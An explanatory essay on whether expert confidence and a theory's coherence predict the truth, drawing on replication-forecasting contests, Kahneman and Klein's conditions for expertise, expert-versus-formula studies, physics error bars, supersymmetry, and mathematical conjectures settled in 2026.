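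Computer programs have had more mixed results than people. SCORE tried three automated methods, and none was consistently good at predicting which claims would replicate. In 2025 the Center for Open Science held a public competition on the problem. Teams received data from past replications to train their programs, then had to score each new claim from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to replicate.

The organizers judged the entries by their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the claim replicates, since (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, but 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who knows nothing and always says 0.5 will get exactly 0.25. Tyner, in *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, gives the results of the three rounds, the last of which he reported in August 2026, counting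 each team's best entry:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate of the claims with the highest 20% of scores | 4 points above the lowest 20% | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate of the claims with the lowest 20% of scores | | 33% | 29% |

In the first round, the scores gave almost no information about which claims would replicate. By the second, they separated the claims that replicated from those that didn't well, and a claim's score was also close to its chance of replicating. The third round had only 41 claims, all from a project on health behavior, so its results are less certain. The programs still ranked the claims nearly as well as in the second round, but almost half of the teams did worse than they would have by scoring every claim 0.5. The main reason seems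 to have been poor calibration, as the claims with the highest scores replicated much less often than the scores implied.

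## How far expert confidence has matched later results

People who forecast replications judge many similar claims and learn the answers within a few years. A scientist choosing between two theories may wait decades for an answer. The difference matters because of two conditions that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose hunches were often right, while Kahneman had spent much of his career on errors of judgment. They expected to disagree, but concluded together that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if:

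- the situation offers reliable signs of what is happening or about to happen, and
- the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs.

Nurses who care for sick newborns meet both conditions. They see many babies and soon find out which ones had infections. In one study, nurses could detect infections before blood tests came back positive, partly from signs that weren't yet in the medical literature. Stock traders get feedback every day but have little to learn from it, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

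Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for telling which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

### Why a coherent story feels certain

In the 1950s Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew each candidate and could tell how well they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as confident about the next candidate. Kahneman called this the illusion of validity.

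His explanation is that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, not on how good it is. For example, Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1974 that people feel surer predicting the final grades of a student who got all Bs in the first year than those of a student who got a mixture of As and Cs.

Pieces of evidence often agree because they repeat the same information. For example, if two tests each have a correlation of 0.5 with later grades, together they account for 50% of the variation in grades when they are uncorrelated with each other, but only 28% when their correlation with each other is 0.8. One test alone accounts for 25%. The correlated tests will agree more often, so someone using them will probably feel more confident while making worse predictions.

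Leaving out evidence can also make a story more coherent. In 1996 Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Tversky had people read about legal disputes and predict how a jury would decide. Those who read only one side's arguments were more confident than those who read both, although they knew they were missing half the case.

Confidence based on a theory's coherence has some value, because coherent sets of claims were more often true in Hartmann and Trpin's simulations. But it will be too high when the theory's parts agree because someone chose them to fit, or when nobody has looked for evidence against it. Kahneman and Klein advise judging an expert's prediction by whether the field has regular patterns and whether the expert has had a chance to learn them, not by how sure the expert feels.

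### Whether scientists get enough practice

Choosing between theories in physics or chemistry usually meets the first condition, because nature is regular. It mostly fails the second, because a scientist may take sides on only a few major theories in a career and may not live to learn the result. Wegener died in 1930, about three decades before geologists accepted that continents move.

Meanwhile, scientists get plenty of feedback from one another. If colleagues find the same theory satisfying for the same reasons, their agreement will seem to confirm that it is true. This is a little like the typhoid doctor's record, although nothing corrected him and experiments can eventually correct scientists.

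Scientists can still have expertise. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found expertise among astronomers, physicists and mathematicians, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. They add that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking unpaid bills and bad at spotting fraud. Similarly, a physicist who can immediately spot an error in a calculation has probably done thousands of calculations, but has had no such practice at predicting which theory of gravity will survive the next century.

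### Experts and simple formulas

In many fields, researchers can compare experts' predictions with those of a formula. Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in 1954, mostly involving clinical psychologists, and the formulas were more accurate in almost every one. William Grove and colleagues later reviewed 136 studies, mainly in psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63, experts did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 65.

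The formulas are often very simple. *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough* (Bishop and Trout, 2002) describes one that predicts the auction prices of mature Bordeaux wines from their age and the weather in the region. It accounts for 83% of the variation in price. For many predictions about people, a formula that gives every factor the same weight works nearly as well as one with carefully chosen weights.

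Experts predict less accurately than formulas partly because they are inconsistent. Lewis Goldberg (1970) asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests which of 861 patients were psychotic and which were neurotic. He then built a formula to imitate each clinician's judgments. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula always gives the same answer for the same information, while a person may not.

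Experts can also do worse when they have more information. According to Bishop and Trout, admissions and hiring officers predict less accurately after an unstructured interview than they would have without one. The interview presumably gives them the same sense of knowing someone that Kahneman had.

A formula can miss something important. For example, anyone who learns that a man has broken his leg should ignore a formula's prediction of how often he goes to the movies. But when researchers let experts overrule a formula, the experts find too many such exceptions and end up less accurate than the formula alone.

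Bishop and Trout conclude that philosophers shouldn't treat the sense of understanding as a sign of knowledge. These studies are good evidence against trusting that sense when predicting how patients, students or employees will turn out. They are harder to apply to scientific theories, because researchers built the formulas from many past cases with known outcomes, and nobody has yet assembled a comparable set of theories. The formulas were also often wrong, though less often than the experts.

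Kahneman and Klein point out that formulas outperform experts most when the available signs are weak. The studies don't show experts overlooking strong, obvious signs that a formula picked up. If the same is true in science, researchers will usually notice decisive evidence. Their impressions will be least reliable when evidence is thin, which is also when they have little else to rely on.

#### Tetlock's forecasters

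The political psychologist Philip Tetlock followed expert forecasts of political and economic events for about fifteen years and published the results in 2005. The 284 experts were no better at long-range forecasting than people who just read the newspapers. They were also overconfident. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and roughly a quarter of those they called certain didn't. Kahneman and Klein argue that the experts did poorly because history depends on too many accidents for anyone to forecast it far ahead.

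Tetlock found that experts who explained most events with one big idea were less accurate than those who combined several smaller ones, and were especially poor at long-range forecasts in their own specialties. This is close to comparing people with more and less satisfying theories, because one idea that explains most events is both simple and broad. However, the forecasts were about politics rather than science, and Tetlock sorted the experts by how they thought, not by how satisfying they found their explanations.

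In a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers gave volunteers shorter-range questions, most of which had answers within a year. Some volunteers were accurate year after year. This fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because these forecasters were forecasting more predictable events and could learn from their mistakes.

### Error bars in physics

Physicists report the uncertainty whenever they publish a measurement. If a team reports a length of 100 ± 3, the 3 is usually the standard error. If the team has estimated it correctly, the true value should lie between 97 and 103 about 68% of the time. Later, more precise measurements can show whether the true value was in that range.

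In 1986, Henrion and Fischhoff compared the stated uncertainty in measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, with later results. They counted how often a new result differed from an old one by more than 2.3 times the old standard error, a method described in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999). Differences that large should occur about 2% of the time, but they occurred between about 10% and 40% of the time. According to the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, the share was 7% for 306 estimates of particle properties. For seven smaller sets of measurements, it ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

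Commenters on the blog suggested that journals might favor unusual results, which would make error bars look too narrow even if each team had calculated its own correctly. Hanson replied that physicists publish almost all measurements of this kind.

Measurements can become more accurate without becoming better calibrated. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) examines successive measurements of how long a neutron survives outside an atomic nucleus. The errors and the error bars both shrank over the years, so the results missed by as many standard errors as before. From larger datasets, Hammitt and Shlyakhter estimate that physical measurements are off by more than two standard errors about 25% of the time, rather than the expected 5%. For forecasts of population and energy use, the figure is almost 50%.

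Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared measurements of the same quantity with one another instead of with a later accepted value. He used about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and calculated this for each pair:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and u₁ and u₂ are their standard errors. If one team reports 100 ± 3 and another 110 ± 4, the difference is 10 and the combined error is 5, so z is 2. Bailey found far more large disagreements than there should have been:

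| Kind of measurement | z above 2 | z above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Laboratories measuring the same sample or standard | 35% | 12% |
| Expected if the error bars were right | 4.6% | 0.00006% |

The row for physical constants covers only seven, and measurements of one, the strength of gravity, are notoriously inconsistent. Leaving gravity out reduced the number of extreme disagreements. Even so, physicists had not estimated their errors noticeably better than medical researchers had.

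Many of the errors came from causes nobody had thought of. For five years, physicists at the European laboratory CERN measured the mass of a particle called the Z boson without realizing that electric trains were affecting the result. Current leaking from a nearby railway line ran through their accelerator and changed its magnetic field.

Practice seemed to help in some cases. When six leading national laboratories measured physical standards such as length and mass, their disagreements were close to the expected pattern. The same laboratories' chemical analyses, such as the amount of mercury in salmon, disagreed far too often. Weather forecasters, who learn every day whether they were right, are well calibrated about the chance of rain.

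#### Agreement on the wrong value

Bailey also found that physics measurements agreed better when they were made around the same time, which suggests that physicists were influenced by earlier results or shared the same methods. According to *Escape from Zanzibar*, several measurements of the speed of light made between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 kilometers per second below the one physicists accept today. In 1941, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a figure for the speed of light and gave its error as only ±4 kilometers per second.

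The title of *Escape from Zanzibar* refers to an old story about a retired sea captain in Zanzibar who fired a gun at noon every day. He set his watch by the clock in a watchmaker's window, and the watchmaker set that clock by the captain's gun, so the watch and clock always agreed even though neither man knew the correct time.

Researchers check unexpected results more carefully than expected ones, so mistakes that agree with earlier work are more likely to go unnoticed. Bailey therefore thinks physicists' expectations have hidden some disagreements, and that his figures for physics would probably be worse without this effect.

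These results support the overconfidence claim for measurements, but error bars measure confidence in a number, not in an explanation. A theory can also survive when measurements are less accurate than physicists thought. Physicists in 1941 had the wrong value for the speed of light, but that speed is still fixed in a vacuum, as relativity requires.

### Naturalness and supersymmetry

Many particle physicists expected CERN's Large Hadron Collider to find a new family of particles. They reasoned from the mass of the Higgs boson, which is about 125 GeV (a proton's is about 1 GeV). According to quantum theory, other particles contribute to this mass, and their contributions grow with the highest energy at which the theory still applies. If it applies up to about 10¹⁹ GeV, where quantum effects of gravity become important, enormous contributions have to cancel to more than 30 decimal places to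 leave a mass as small as 125 GeV.

Physicists call a theory natural if it doesn't need such a precise cancellation. Supersymmetry makes the Higgs boson's mass natural by giving every known particle a heavier partner. The partners' contributions to the mass have the opposite sign, so they automatically cancel most of the known particles' contributions. But the heavier the partners are, the more is left over, so to keep the mass natural they shouldn't be much heavier than about 1,000 GeV, which the collider could reach.

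Supersymmetry was also satisfying because it made the strengths of three of the fundamental forces meet at a single very high energy, and because its lightest partner particle could have been the unseen dark matter that holds galaxies together. In 2014 the physicists Joseph Lykken and Maria Spiropulu wrote in *Scientific American* that most of the world's particle physicists believed supersymmetry must be true.

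The collider found the Higgs boson in 2012 but has found no partners. In the simplest versions of the theory, the partners of the particles that hold nuclei together would now have to weigh more than 2,000 GeV. Some physicists had bet bottles of cognac that a partner would turn up by June 2016, and others had bet against it. The Nobel laureate David Gross was among those who lost and paid.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued in *Lost in Math* (2018) that her colleagues had mistaken a standard of beauty for evidence. We can call a precise cancellation improbable only if we know how likely the possible values were, and we have just one universe to observe. For example, if every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance of getting a number smaller than 10⁻³⁴ is 1 in 10³⁴. If the number is instead equally likely to fall in each power of ten from 10⁻⁴⁰ up to 1, the chance is 15%.

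Defenders of naturalness reply that the Higgs problem involves more than one small number. Two huge, seemingly unrelated quantities have to match almost exactly, and most ways of assigning probabilities make that unlikely. They also point to past successes. In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used similar reasoning to estimate the mass of the charm quark, a few months before physicists discovered the particle. The CERN theorist Gian Giudice used this example to defend naturalness before the collider began taking data, but by 2017 he was writing about a "post-naturalness era".

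Naturalness is more than a matter of taste, as its defenders say, because it led to a definite prediction. But its record was mixed before the collider opened. The energy of empty space is at least 10⁵⁰ times smaller than a natural theory would suggest, and nobody knows why.

The collider has not refuted supersymmetry either. The simplest full version has about 100 adjustable quantities, and physicists can choose them to make the partner particles too heavy to find. Doing so gives up much of what made the theory attractive, because it then requires the precise cancellation again.

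How much the result should lower someone's confidence depends on what they predicted. Suppose that a physicist gave supersymmetry a 70% chance of being true and was 90% sure that the collider would find the partners if it was. After the collider found nothing, the chance should have fallen to 19%. If the physicist had expected the collider to find them only half the time, it should have fallen to 54%. (These numbers are invented, since hardly anyone published theirs.)

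This is one expectation in one field. The same theorists had also expected the Higgs boson, or something like it, which was a fairly satisfying idea too. The Higgs boson was later found, and Stephen Hawking lost a $100 bet that it wouldn't be.

### Mathematical conjectures settled in 2026

Mathematicians often believe a statement long before anyone proves it. In 2026 they learned whether several famous conjectures were true, so we can compare what they had believed with the answers.

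#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that the zeros of a certain function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed, all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. Bernhard Riemann called this "very probable" in 1859, as quoted in Scott Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Riemann had made a few quick attempts at a proof, then put the question aside because he didn't need the answer for what he was doing.

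Most mathematicians came to believe the Riemann hypothesis. Computers have checked more than ten trillion zeros without finding one off the predicted line, and André Weil and Pierre Deligne proved similar statements about other functions. But John Littlewood, a leading expert on the subject, wrote in 1962 that he thought the hypothesis was false and that there was no evidence for it.

Littlewood showed in 1914 that a long run of confirming cases can mislead. A standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number had come out too high in every case checked, but he proved that it must sometimes come out too low. The first such case probably occurs at a number with more than 300 digits, far beyond any table of primes.

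The majority was right about the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved in November 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Kai Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians checked every step with several computer programs.

#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to work out whether a set of statements can each be made true or false so that every condition on a list is satisfied, where each condition involves three statements. With n statements, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Better methods had reduced this to about 1.31ⁿ steps, but according to the hypothesis, every method needs at least cⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than 1. According to a stronger version, no method does much better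 than 2ⁿ if the conditions can involve more statements.

Researchers used the two hypotheses to show that hundreds of other problems were hard. Both hypotheses were shown to be false in October 2026, and many of those results lost their support, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. These results had fitted together well, but they weren't independent evidence for the hypotheses, because researchers had derived them by assuming the hypotheses were true.

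At least one expert, the complexity theorist Ryan Williams, had published his odds. In a 2019 article, he gave the original hypothesis a 70% chance of being true and the stronger one 25%. His Brier scores are 0.49 and 0.06, for an average of 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50% both times. Two related forecasts by one person can't show whether experts are calibrated, but he was much less confident than researchers' frequent reliance on the hypotheses would suggest.

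#### Multiplication

Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the method children learn takes about n² steps. Around 1960 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do much better. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, heard him say so at a seminar and within a week found a faster method, which takes about n^1.585 steps.

In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a much faster method, and conjectured that the best possible one would take about n log n steps to multiply two n-digit numbers. For million-digit numbers, ignoring constant factors, that is about 20 million steps, compared with a trillion for the school method. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that achieved n log n in 2019. Harvey said at the time that they expected it to be the fastest possible, although nobody could prove it.

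In October 2026 OpenAI published a multiplication method that takes very slightly fewer than n log n steps. Harvey confirmed in a note that month that n log n had been widely believed to be the best possible. Experts have therefore been wrong twice about the limit for multiplication, though only very slightly the second time.

#### Why a tally would mislead

One of these three beliefs held up and two didn't, but they rested on different kinds of evidence. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians had trillions of checked cases and proofs of similar statements. For the other two, the main evidence was that capable people had looked for a faster method and hadn't found one. This resembles Lavoisier's case for caloric and has the weakness Stanford described, since the best method may be one nobody has thought of.

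Even a tally of hundreds of conjectures wouldn't show how often mathematicians are right, because it could include only those that someone had settled. A single fast method is enough to refute the claim that a problem is hard, but a proof has to rule out every possible fast method. Suppose experts believe 100 such claims and are right about 80. If researchers refute half of the 20 false claims and prove 5% of the 80 true ones, they will have settled 14 claims, 10 of them false. Judged by those 14, the experts would appear to be wrong 71% of the time instead of 20%.

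Fame also affects which problems people remember and which they try to solve. A better test would start with a list of conjectures and the odds experts gave each one beforehand, as in Ryan Williams's list, and would count the ones that are still unsettled. Polls of experts are rare. The best known are William Gasarch's surveys about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. In 2019, 88% of respondents thought the answer was no, but the question is still open.

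Believing a conjecture also differs from believing an explanation. A conjecture is a claim that something is true, not an account of why, so it is more like a finding. However sure mathematicians feel, they don't accept a conjecture as established until they have a proof, whereas scientists have to accept explanations without one. Even a proof doesn't always bring understanding. According to Kai Williams, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of computer code, which shows that Riemann was right, but nobody could read it through and feel that they knew why.
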